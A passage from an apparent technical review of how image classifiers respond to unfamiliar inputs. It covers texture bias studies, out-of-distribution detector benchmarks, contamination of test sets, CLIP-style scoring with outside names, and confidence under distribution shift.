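A threshold on confidence alone rejected every black, white and single-colour image for all three classifiers. Both the familiarity hypothesis and the drift towards a constant output would predict this for a plain grey image. The threshold also rejected all the binary noise, although the evolutionary search had found static-like images that AlexNet labelled with 99% confidence. The networks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that the results of a worst-case search are a poor guide to how classifiers respond to unoptimised noise.

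Stripes are the exception, as the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1k accepted 60.5% of them. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that confidence-based detectors performed at about chance level on photographs of striped textures. Acceptance does not require high confidence, however. Bitterwolf and colleagues put the MSP threshold at a confidence of only 0.38 for a vision transformer and a ResNet-50.

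The worst failures came from detectors that use the penultimate features, including some of the best detectors on photographs of unseen objects. The Mahalanobis distance, the relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which combines features with logits, each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 models. The cosine score did so on 7. The small feature norms that Müller and Hein found for noise and plain colours may explain the difference. A short feature vector can lie fairly close to the class averages whatever its direction, so its Mahalanobis distance can be small enough for the image to be classed as familiar, whereas the cosine score ignores the vector's length.

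All-black and all-white images matter in practice because a broken or covered camera can produce them. With the pre-trained ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black and every white image but only 2.8% of random colours, so an average over all plain colours would hide this weakness. However, the 400 black images differ only in size and file format, so a 100% failure rate on them amounts to getting one picture wrong. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend counting failed tests and keeping these results out of any average over photographs.

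### One object's shape with another's texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely on an object's shape or its texture, using pictures in which the two belong to different classes. In their best-known example, a standard ResNet-50 labelled a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 0.81 and a photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with 0.71. When they redrew the cat with elephant skin, the network labelled it "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 0.64.

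The study used 1,280 cue-conflict images, made from 160 images of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images, across 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. Style transfer kept each object's contours but gave its surface the visual statistics of a texture image. The study used only source images that all four of its networks had classified correctly, so that a wrong answer on a mixture could not be due to a source image that was too hard to classify.

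People and networks worked on the same pictures. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise to interrupt further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues mapped the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes to the 16 categories. They then counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture and calculated the percentage that matched the shape:

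| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the measure as $n_s/(n_t+n_s)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. A network with 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers scores 25%, and so does a network that has 20 and 60 and matches neither cue on the other 1,200 images.

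Other results in the same work support the idea that local detail is enough for many ImageNet-1k images. BagNet-9 is a version of ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't relate distant parts of the picture. It still had the right class among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet-1k images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. This training raised the percentage of shape answers on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. The preference for texture therefore depends heavily on the training images and is not fixed by the architecture.

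### The objection of 2025

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict images favour texture over shape. First, the "texture" also carries colour and pieces of shape. One image combines the outline of a boat with a texture made from chairs, and parts of the chairs remain visible. Geirhos and colleagues had allowed for this by counting a picture full of bottles as a bottle texture. Second, style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture occupies far more of the image than the shape does. In the human experiments, the response icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards the shape.

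*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), an earlier study, confirms that the background matters. The researchers made the background of the cue-conflict images white and then gradually restored the original. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned. It also rose as the object became larger, because the textured area grows with the square of the object's size, while the outline grows only in proportion to it. The 78% for ResNet-50 is therefore partly a result of how much texture the images contain.

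Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. For the comparison with people, they used 800 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 categories. They disturbed shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. Shuffling 9 squares breaks up the overall outline, and shuffling 36 also breaks up the parts. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written category names.

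The table shows each group's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original pictures. CLIP is a vision transformer trained on images paired with captions.

| | 9 shuffled squares | 36 shuffled squares | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
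| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed and almost three quarters when the picture was split into 36 pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts, and that better training reduces this dependence a good deal, since the same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 61.8%.

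However, shape was suppressed more strongly than texture. Burgert and colleagues measured that a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the original texture, while shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape. The milder loss of texture would cause a smaller drop in accuracy even in a network that relied on both equally. They also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges between squares, which can themselves mislead a network. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so they are typical examples of their categories.

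The disagreement is partly about terminology, because the chair parts and small bottles that Geirhos and colleagues called texture are close to what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. The results of the two experiments agree more than their titles suggest. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy after the overall outline was removed, so it can mostly do without the arrangement of the whole object, which fits the BagNet result. It was also much more sensitive than people to disruption at the scale of small parts. The claim that convolutional networks inherently prefer texture no longer holds, and the 78% figure does not measure how much ResNet-50 relies on texture in ordinary photographs.

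The suppression results have limited relevance to the linen image. Smoothing a cat's fur tests whether texture is necessary for recognising a cat, whereas the close-up of cloth raises the question of whether texture is sufficient for a confident label. A network with many ways to recognise a doormat could still give that label to an image showing only threads. Elephant skin alone was sufficient for a confident label, but elephants, unlike linen, belong to a listed class.

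### Confidence on textures alone

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tested on a large scale whether texture alone is enough for a confident classification. They ran 362,880 synthetic texture images from 56 categories, such as "woven", "grid" and "fluffy", through networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of the images, about 7%, with confidence above 96%.

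Many of the labels were sensible. Waffled textures were labelled "waffle iron", grids "window screen" and knitted textures "cardigan". A picture of knitted wool may show part of a cardigan, so some of these predictions are hard to call wrong, and the 7% can't be read as the rate of confident errors on images outside the 1,000 classes. Other associations, such as paisley with "apron", look more like the result of coincidences in the training photographs.

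Hoak and colleagues then examined whether misleading textures explain natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs of known objects that networks misclassify with high confidence. The dataset ImageNet-A contains 7,500 of them. To identify the texture in a photograph, they compared the network's 1,000 output probabilities with its typical responses to each of 56 texture categories and chose the closest match. They also determined the most common texture for each object class. In more than 90% of the natural adversarial examples, the identified texture differed from the most common texture of the true class. In up to 60%, depending on the network, it matched the most common texture of the wrongly predicted class but not that of the true class.

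The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the identified texture and the true class would differ in about 98% of cases by chance if they were unrelated and all 56 categories were equally common. The 60% figure is more informative, because on the same assumptions the texture would match the predicted class only about 2% of the time. But the method derives both the texture and the predicted class from the same output probabilities. If a network labels a photograph of a lizard "honeycomb" because of the animal's outline, its output resembles its response to honeycomb textures, and the method reports a honeycomb texture whether or not the photograph contains one.

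Hoak and colleagues checked the method against human judgement on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Ten graduate students each chose the best of four textures for 200 images and agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". This suggests that the method picks up real textures much of the time. Showing that the texture causes the errors would require a different experiment that changes only the texture of a misclassified photograph.

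### A case study with five generated scenes

Image generators can produce whole scenes that a photographer is unlikely to come across, whereas style transfer and texture collections isolate one cue. In *Uncertainty in AI*, Idowu and Almasoud (2023) used DALL-E to make five such scenes from descriptions such as a snail wearing a graduation cap and a chainsaw made of flowers and leaves. The study is tiny, but it covers labels, confidence and attribution maps for the same kind of unfamiliar image.

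Five networks trained on ImageNet classified the scenes. An ensemble of the five also classified them by averaging the networks' probabilities for each class and picking the class with the highest average. The table lists each network's answer. "Station wagon" counts as correct for the car.

| | Chainsaw | Lion | Snail | Car | Dam | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | chainsaw | lion | snail | station wagon | dam | 5 |
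| DenseNet121 | wheelbarrow | lion | snail | station wagon | dam | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | chainsaw | chow chow | snail | station wagon | dam | 4 |
| VGG16 | wheelbarrow | lion | slug | station wagon | dam | 3 |
| AlexNet | greenhouse | chow chow | mousetrap | tent | dam | 1 |
| Ensemble | chainsaw | lion | snail | station wagon | dam | 5 |
| Ensemble confidence | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.995 | |

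Idowu and Almasoud describe the ensemble as even better than ResNet-50, but both models got all five images right. The chainsaw made of plants is in effect another cue-conflict image. ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet identified the object by its shape, although both favoured texture in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment. AlexNet labelled it "greenhouse", which fits the leaves.

All five true labels were among the 1,000 known classes, so these scenes are a case of covariate shift and give no evidence about unseen objects. The ensemble was underconfident on them, with an average confidence of 0.48 and an accuracy of 100%. A detector with the 0.38 threshold mentioned above would have rejected the correctly labelled snail and car.

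Disagreement between the networks explains only part of the low confidence. For the chainsaw, the votes split between three labels and the average was 0.42. For the car, four of the five networks agreed on "station wagon" but the average was only 0.34, so the individual networks must also have had low confidence. ImageNet-1k has several classes for kinds of car, and the networks may have divided the probability among them.

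Idowu and Almasoud also report the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 10 when all 1,000 classes are equally likely. The scenes fall in the same order by entropy as by confidence: 4.41 for the snail, 3.31 for the car, 2.78 for the lion, 2.56 for the chainsaw and 0.04 for the dam. Their third measure, a variance, is harder to interpret. Its value for the chainsaw is 0.316, but five probabilities can't have a variance that high, so it can't simply be the spread of the five networks' confidence in "chainsaw".

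For a second test they collected five new pictures, four from DALL-E and one photograph of a cat, and used only ResNet-50. It classified four of them correctly but labelled the fifth, a snail, "rhinoceros beetle". They then rotated three of the pictures and applied an unspecified filter to the other two, and ResNet-50 got all five wrong. It labelled the filtered cat "bucket" and the filtered chainsaw "padlock". After rotation, it labelled the teddy bear "cowboy hat", the lion "mask" and the snail "chocolate syrup".

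Five pictures are too few to estimate an error rate, even with a drop from four correct answers to none. In a random sample, four correct out of five would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 28% to 99%, and none out of five with anything up to 52%. This sample wasn't random, because Idowu and Almasoud chose the scenes and the changes themselves. They turned the teddy bear and snail pictures upside down, which is a large change for a network that has seen mostly upright photographs. They give no confidences for this test, so we don't know whether "bucket" and "padlock" were confident errors or weak guesses.

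Idowu and Almasoud drew SmoothGrad maps to explain the predictions. For the correctly labelled lion, the map concentrated on the animal and left out the water, ship and coffee. The map for the cat covered the whole animal in the original picture but only part of its body in the filtered version. For the chainsaw classified as a "padlock", the map concentrated on the engine and left out the saw. ResNet-50 classified a snail as a rhinoceros beetle, and Idowu and Almasoud suggest that it mistook the edge of the graduation cap for the beetle's horn or hind leg.

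These readings are plausible, but Idowu and Almasoud made them after they knew the predictions, and nothing in the study could have contradicted them. A map shows where the influential pixels are, but not which features the network detected there. The map would look the same whether the edge of a cap resembled a horn, a leg or neither. Only controlled comparisons of maps can establish whether a viewer would spot an error without knowing the answer. There is reason to doubt that a viewer would, because the map for the chainsaw image still highlighted the chainsaw when the label was "padlock".

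## Benchmark tests on photographs of textures and unseen objects

Photographs resemble what people submit to a classifier more closely than noise or generated scenes do. In the standard test, researchers mix ImageNet-1k validation images with photographs that should show none of the 1,000 classes, and measure what share of the added photographs a detector accepts as familiar. For one strong recent network, that share ranges from about 1% to 65% depending on the test set. It therefore matters how researchers chose the added photographs and whether any of them show one of the 1,000 classes.

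### How researchers chose the photographs

The Describable Textures Dataset, usually shortened to Textures, has 5,640 photographs of 47 patterns, such as striped, waffled and cobwebbed. It comes from research on texture recognition, and its patterns were chosen without regard to the ImageNet-1k labels. Another common test set has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species from iNaturalist, a website where users post and identify wildlife. A third, Places, has about 10,000 photographs of 50 kinds of scene.

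Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, deliberately made ImageNet-O difficult. They started with ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection gathered in the same way as ImageNet-1k, and removed the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes. They ran the remaining images through a ResNet-50, kept those it confidently assigned to one of the 1,000 classes, and picked 2,000 good ones by hand. ImageNet-O therefore can't show how often a classifier gives unseen objects confident labels. If the network were confident about 5 of every 100 such photographs, only those 5 could enter the set.

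NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of an object from an ImageNet-1k class. They interpreted the class labels broadly. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because "orangutan" is a keyword for one class, even though that class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species. They chose the 64 classes to be varied and challenging, and point out that nobody can randomly sample from all the concepts a classifier might be given.

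The newest set, Fi-ImageNet-1k (2026), comes from the ImageNet-1k validation set. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these images, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. The annotators used reverse image search, a description generated by a language model and comparisons with similar classes. They assigned 962 of the images to a known class and could not agree on a label for 980. The remaining 655 show 522 kinds of thing outside the label list, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" and a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

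### Results with current classifiers

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors on 15 test sets. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for two of the classifiers, using the best detector for each combination of classifier and test set. EVA02-L, the large version of the EVA-02 transformer, was the most accurate of the eight on familiar images.

| Test set | Images | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
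|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 31.4 | 1.2 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 59.4 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 69.2 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 64.1 | 18.8 |
| Textures | 5,640 | 33.7 | 21.2 |
| Places | 10,000 | 64.9 | 25.3 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 80.2 | 65.0 |

For EVA02-L, the best detector on Textures, NINCO, ImageNet-O and Fi-ImageNet-1k was Mahalanobis++, the improved Mahalanobis distance from Müller and Hein. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, set out the calculation. It first divides the penultimate feature vector $\phi(x)$ by its length, which gives $\hat\phi(x)$. It then measures the squared distance to the average vector $\mu_c$ of each class:

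$$d_c(x) = \big(\hat\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\hat\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The score is the distance to the nearest class. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within classes, and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. If two uncorrelated features have typical spreads of 0.1 and 0.02 within a class, a deviation of 0.1 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 25 in the second. The method needs only familiar training images.

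On Fi-ImageNet-1k, better classifiers help more than better detectors. With plain MSP, a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images also accepted 562 of the 655 unfamiliar ones with ResNet-50 (an FPR95 of 85.8%) and 462 with EVA02-L (70.5%). The best of the 21 detectors lowered FPR95 by only about 5.5 percentage points for each network. Rozumnyi and colleagues later extended the test to 30 classifiers, and the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, for a network with 6.7 billion parameters.

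Choosing the best detector separately for each test set makes all of these figures somewhat optimistic, because a user can't know in advance which detector will suit new images. Even with one detector used for every set, EVA02-L accepted 12 percentage points more of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k than of those in the next hardest set, so the choice of detector doesn't explain why Fi-ImageNet-1k is so hard. Sampling error, about 4 points either way for 655 images, is also too small to explain the gap.

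EVA02-L also has an advantage that the table doesn't show. It was trained on ImageNet-21k (also called ImageNet-22K) before ImageNet-1k, and ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD both come from that larger collection. Its training may therefore have included the objects in these two sets, even though they are missing from its label list. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend training only on the 1,000 classes for this reason. The overlap may matter less than they feared. Bitterwolf and colleagues noticed no substantial difference in how much pre-training helped between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k and those that don't.

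### Familiar objects in the test sets

These results assume that every image in the test set is unfamiliar. To check this, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of eleven common test sets. For six of these sets, the table gives the share of clear cases that contained an ImageNet-1k object. It also gives the FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured for EVA02-L on each set before and after cleaning, again with the best detector each time. Species is a large collection of iNaturalist photographs, and SSB-hard contains ImageNet-21k classes that are close to known ones.

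| Test set | Images with a known object (%) | FPR95, full set (%) | FPR95, cleaned sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |

Some of this contamination comes from categories that overlap with known classes. Places has a "hayfield" category although "hay" is a known class, and most of the fungi in Species are mushrooms, which are also a known class. In Textures, the patterns "bubbly", "honeycombed", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled" correspond to known classes. Removing these four patterns reduces the contamination only to 20.0%, because many other photographs include a known object. The "striped" photographs, for example, often show zebras.

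A detector that accepts a zebra photograph from Textures is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error. If $q$ is the share of images with known objects, $a$ the share of those that the detector accepts and $f$ its real error rate on the other images, the measured value is

$$\text{FPR95} = q\,a + (1-q)\,f$$

A perfect detector would have $f = 0$. If it also accepted known objects in Textures as often as it accepts validation images, $a$ would be 0.95, and the measured FPR95 would be 0.256 × 0.95, or about 24%, even though the detector made no real errors. The same calculation for Places gives about 57%.

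The figure of 24% has a sampling error because it is based on about 390 clear cases. The true contamination of Textures could plausibly be between 21% and 30%, which would put the figure between 20% and 28%. The calculation also adopts the auditors' strict rule that an image counts as familiar if a known object appears anywhere in it. This rule is reasonable for a classifier that may label any object it finds, but some users would disagree with it. For example, one photograph in the audit shows a flying fox, which is not a known class, with oranges in the background. A confident label of "orange" would not help a user who wants to identify the animal.

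EVA02-L's measured 21.2% on Textures is below 24%, so the assumption that $a = 0.95$ can't hold for it. Mahalanobis++ was the best detector on both the full set and the cleaned sample, so we can put both results into the formula and solve for $a$. This gives about 0.55, with an uncertainty of at least 0.1. The detector apparently rejected almost half of the images with known objects, perhaps because the objects were partly hidden, in the background or too close to the camera. If this estimate is right, about two thirds of the images counted as its errors on Textures contain a known object.

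Contamination can therefore hide real errors as well as add false ones, since wrongly rejecting a zebra lowers the measured FPR95. This favours networks that fail to recognise objects. In another example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer correctly and confidently identified a pole beside an empty desert road, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 recognised nothing with much confidence, and the benchmark counted its rejection of the image as correct. Choosing the detector with the lowest FPR95 on a contaminated set introduces the same bias. On Places, the best detector for EVA02-L changed after the set was cleaned.

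Cleaning also changes how textures compare with unseen objects. On the full sets, Textures seem harder than NINCO for EVA02-L, with an FPR95 of 21.2% against 16.9%. On the 288 clean texture images, its FPR95 is 9.7%, which is below the NINCO figure, and the sampling error of about 3.5 points is too small to reverse that order.

### Why close relatives of known classes are harder than textures

Averages over a test set hide large differences between classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues combined a vision transformer with the older Mahalanobis distance, which gave them the best average result on NINCO. It still accepted most photographs of the following classes:

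| Unseen class | Accepted as familiar (%) | Usual wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98 | sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91 | barn spider |
| Donut | 84 | bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73 | burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69 | carbonara |

Most people can tell a donut from a bagel, though a layperson might also confuse a fur seal with a sea lion. The photographs contain enough information to tell the two animals apart. A transformer trained on the ImageNet-21k classes, which include fur seals, identified 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. A network whose classes include sea lions but not fur seals is not trained to tell them apart, so it can confuse them, as Li and colleagues' small network confused dogs with cats. When it does, neither the logits nor a distance between feature vectors reveals the error.

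Most close-ups of texture lack the shape and parts of any known object. According to the familiarity hypothesis, this should lower the top logit. It should also give the image an unusual feature vector, which a distance such as Mahalanobis++ can detect.

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) used a CLIP transformer to score images by how well they matched the names of the 1,000 classes. With the final layer alone, FPR95 was 57.3% on Textures and 79.7% on NINCO. Averaging the scores from several layers reduced it to 25.5% on Textures but only to 66.7% on NINCO. Earlier layers therefore seem to contain information that helps identify textures as unfamiliar but is less useful for objects similar to the known classes. However, averaging made results worse on one set of scenes and made little difference for transformers trained on labels.

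Texture photographs can still be hard to reject when the pattern is typical of a known class, as with the "striped" category in the tests by Li and colleagues. If the striped photographs included zebras, that may explain part of the result, but not why a ConvNeXt accepted most of the synthetic stripes.

Resemblance also explains part of the difficulty of Fi-ImageNet-1k, where 358 of the 655 images show a close relative of the class on their original label. Rozumnyi and colleagues report an average FPR95 across eight CLIP-type models of 83.1% for these images and 75.6% for the others. Even 75.6% is far above the 55.3% that the same models averaged on Textures, so close relatives do not account for all of the difficulty.

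A likely reason is that these images had already misled people, who checked each one when ImageNet was built and accepted the wrong label. The images also share the style, resolution and framing of ordinary ImageNet-1k images, so a detector has to distinguish them almost entirely by the object. The training set comes from the same process and probably contains similar mistakes. If several of its "electric ray" photographs show other fish, the network has learned to label those fish as electric rays. The 655 images make up only 1.3% of the validation set, and the 65% acceptance rate for EVA02-L is not an estimate for unseen objects in general.

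### Giving the model names for unfamiliar things

Models of the CLIP type can compare an image with any list of names, including names outside the 1,000 classes. They convert the image and each name into vectors and measure the similarity $s$ between them. With outside names on the list, the familiarity score is the share of the total similarity that belongs to known names:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{s/0.01}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{s/0.01} + \sum_{\text{outside}} e^{s/0.01}}$$

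Dividing the similarities by 0.01 magnifies small differences. A name whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight, so one well-matched outside name can be enough to reject an image.

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists of outside names on Fi-ImageNet-1k. One list consisted of the entries in WordNet, a large dictionary database, that were least similar to the known classes. For another, the language model GPT-5.4 listed 20 things that look like each known class but don't belong to it. The last list contained the correct names of the objects in the test set, which no real detector would have. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for SigLIP 2, a recent model of this type, and the average over eight models.

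| Outside names | SigLIP 2 | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| WordNet | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Generated look-alikes | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Correct names | 6.0 | 13.8 |

With the correct names, SigLIP 2 accepted only 6.0% of the unfamiliar images, so its image vectors must contain most of the information needed to separate them from known classes. A real detector, however, lacks a way to anticipate the right names. Even the figure of about 51% may be slightly too favorable, because GPT-5.4 also wrote the image descriptions that the annotators consulted. The names it generated may therefore match the official ones more often than they would match names that people had chosen independently.

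On textures, by contrast, using outside names made detection worse. Averaged over the eight models, FPR95 on Textures was 55.3% with a simple score based only on the known names, 66.4% with the WordNet list and 72.4% with generated look-alikes. Most names in both lists refer to objects rather than surface patterns, so they don't suit these images.

Adding the names of the 47 patterns to the list of labels reduced FPR95 on Textures to 7.5%, but partly because the dataset is contaminated. About 25.6% of the images contain a known object, so a detector that accepts only 7.5% of all images must reject at least 70% of the images with known objects. For example, a photograph of a zebra can match "striped" better than "zebra", and the benchmark counts its rejection as correct even though the model knows the object.

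### Detectors that learn to recognise the test set

Mahalanobis++ needs no unfamiliar images, but some detectors use them to tune a constant or to train a small classifier that separates familiar from unfamiliar features. Researchers usually train such a detector on one half of a test set and evaluate it on the other half. The split prevents the detector from succeeding by memorising individual images, but it can still learn what that test set looks like, for example that unfamiliar images are close-ups of plants.

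Lee and Kang measured how much of the detector's apparent improvement comes from training it on images from the same set used to test it. They used 11 ImageNet-1k networks and five sets of unfamiliar images: Textures, iNaturalist plants, NINCO, SSB-hard and OpenImage-O (general web photographs). In the usual procedure, they trained the detector on half of the set they then tested it on. In their stricter procedure, they trained it only on the other four sets. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

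| What the detector fits | Same set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 |
| One constant, chosen on a separate validation set | 89.40 | 89.41 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.09 | 90.15 |
| Weights for the whole feature vector | 98.91 | 91.65 |

A detector with a weight for every feature seemed to improve AUROC by 9.78 percentage points, but the improvement shrank to 2.52 points on a new test set, so about three quarters of the apparent gain came from recognising the original one. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation set, which is common practice, did not inflate AUROC in this way.

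For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the loss. In feature space, the average image of test set $t$ lies some distance from the average familiar image, in a particular direction. Call the length of this displacement $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$, measured relative to the normal spread of the features, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between it and the average displacement of the other sets. The separation that the detector loses when it has not trained on set $t$ is

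$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

If all kinds of unfamiliar images lay in the same direction, the angle between their directions would be zero and the detector would lose none of the separation. At 60 degrees, it would lose half. When the inputs identified the known classes an image was close to, the average cosine of the angle was 0.42, so plants, textures and other unfamiliar images lay in quite different directions. When the inputs included only how close the image was to its nearest class, second nearest and so on, without identifying the classes, the directions were much more alike and detectors lost less on new sets.

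Li and colleagues similarly found that the directions in feature space that worked for ImageNet-OOD made textures harder to detect. The improvement on new sets was small but positive, which shows that unfamiliar images have something in common. A detector trained on more varied images might lose less of its advantage, because that loss was still shrinking when Lee and Kang reached the largest number of sets available. Contamination also affects their results, because Textures and SSB-hard contain many known objects, and a detector trained on them learns to treat some familiar things as unfamiliar.

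This problem affects the EVA02-L results in the earlier tables at most mildly. Rozumnyi and colleagues trained no detector on unfamiliar images, but picking the best of 21 detectors for each test set uses the test results. Tuning one constant directly on the test set inflated Lee and Kang's AUROC by 0.52 points.

### How confident classifiers are on these photographs

FPR95 measures how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar images, so a high value does not mean that the classifier is confident about the unfamiliar ones. If we halved every confidence a classifier reports, the threshold would also halve, so FPR95 and AUROC would stay the same even though the classifier would be much less overconfident. Scores such as Mahalanobis++ do not use the confidence at all.

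Even with MSP, accepted images can have low confidence. At the threshold of 0.38 mentioned earlier, an unfamiliar photograph counts as the same error whether its confidence is 0.40 or 0.99. Bitterwolf and colleagues also report that, with MSP, the ResNet-50 they tested accepted an average of 72.4% of the images per NINCO class. If the same threshold applies, roughly 72% of these photographs had a confidence above 0.38, but we can't tell from this figure how many exceeded 0.9.

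In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) compared models' average confidence on ImageNet-O and on ordinary validation images. They tested ResNets with 50 to 200 layers and ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s. All of these models were more confident, on average, about the unseen objects in ImageNet-O than about the known objects in the validation images. They also tested an "epinet", a small network added to a ResNet to improve its uncertainty estimates. It did slightly better but still hardly separated the two sets of images.

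ResNet-50's high confidence on ImageNet-O follows from how Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images. The results for the deeper networks are more informative because they show that different ResNets make many of the same confident mistakes, and averaging 30 networks can't remove a mistake that most of them share.

Lu and colleagues also calculated the softmax over only 200 of the 1,000 classes, following the original design of ImageNet-O. This can raise confidence considerably. In the earlier formula for equal rivals, a logit lead of 5 gives a confidence of 0.13 with 1,000 classes but 0.43 with 200. The comparison between known and unseen objects is still fair in that both used the same 200 classes, but the confidence levels don't apply to an ordinary ImageNet-1k classifier.

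*Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data* (2023) plots the distribution of maximum softmax probability (MSP) for ImageNet photographs and for iNaturalist plants, Textures and two sets of scenes. The curves for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap considerably, so many unfamiliar photographs get a confidence that would be normal for a known object. The plots don't show which images in the unfamiliar sets actually contain a known object. More than half of the sampled Places photographs do, so a good classifier should produce some overlap on that set.

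The clearest evidence that classifiers respond to textures with very high confidence comes from the synthetic images of Hoak and colleagues. An earlier study by two of the same researchers used the photographs in the Textures dataset and found similar links between patterns and labels, such as polka dots with "shower curtain". However, it counted how often each label occurred, and a classifier can assign a label often but with low confidence.

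## Tests on known objects under changed conditions

A known object keeps its correct label when its appearance changes, so we can measure how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers mostly use four test sets for this, and each changes the pictures in a different way.

### What the test sets change

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet validation photographs to which software has added noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and frost, or digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) designed it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to test how classifiers handle everyday corruption rather than changes optimised by an attacker. Studies use 15 or 19 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The object and its label stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption.

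ImageNet-R tests changes in style with 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet-1k classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) describes how its makers searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and had annotators keep the pictures that showed a lighthouse. They did not use all 1,000 classes, partly because annotators would struggle to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier.

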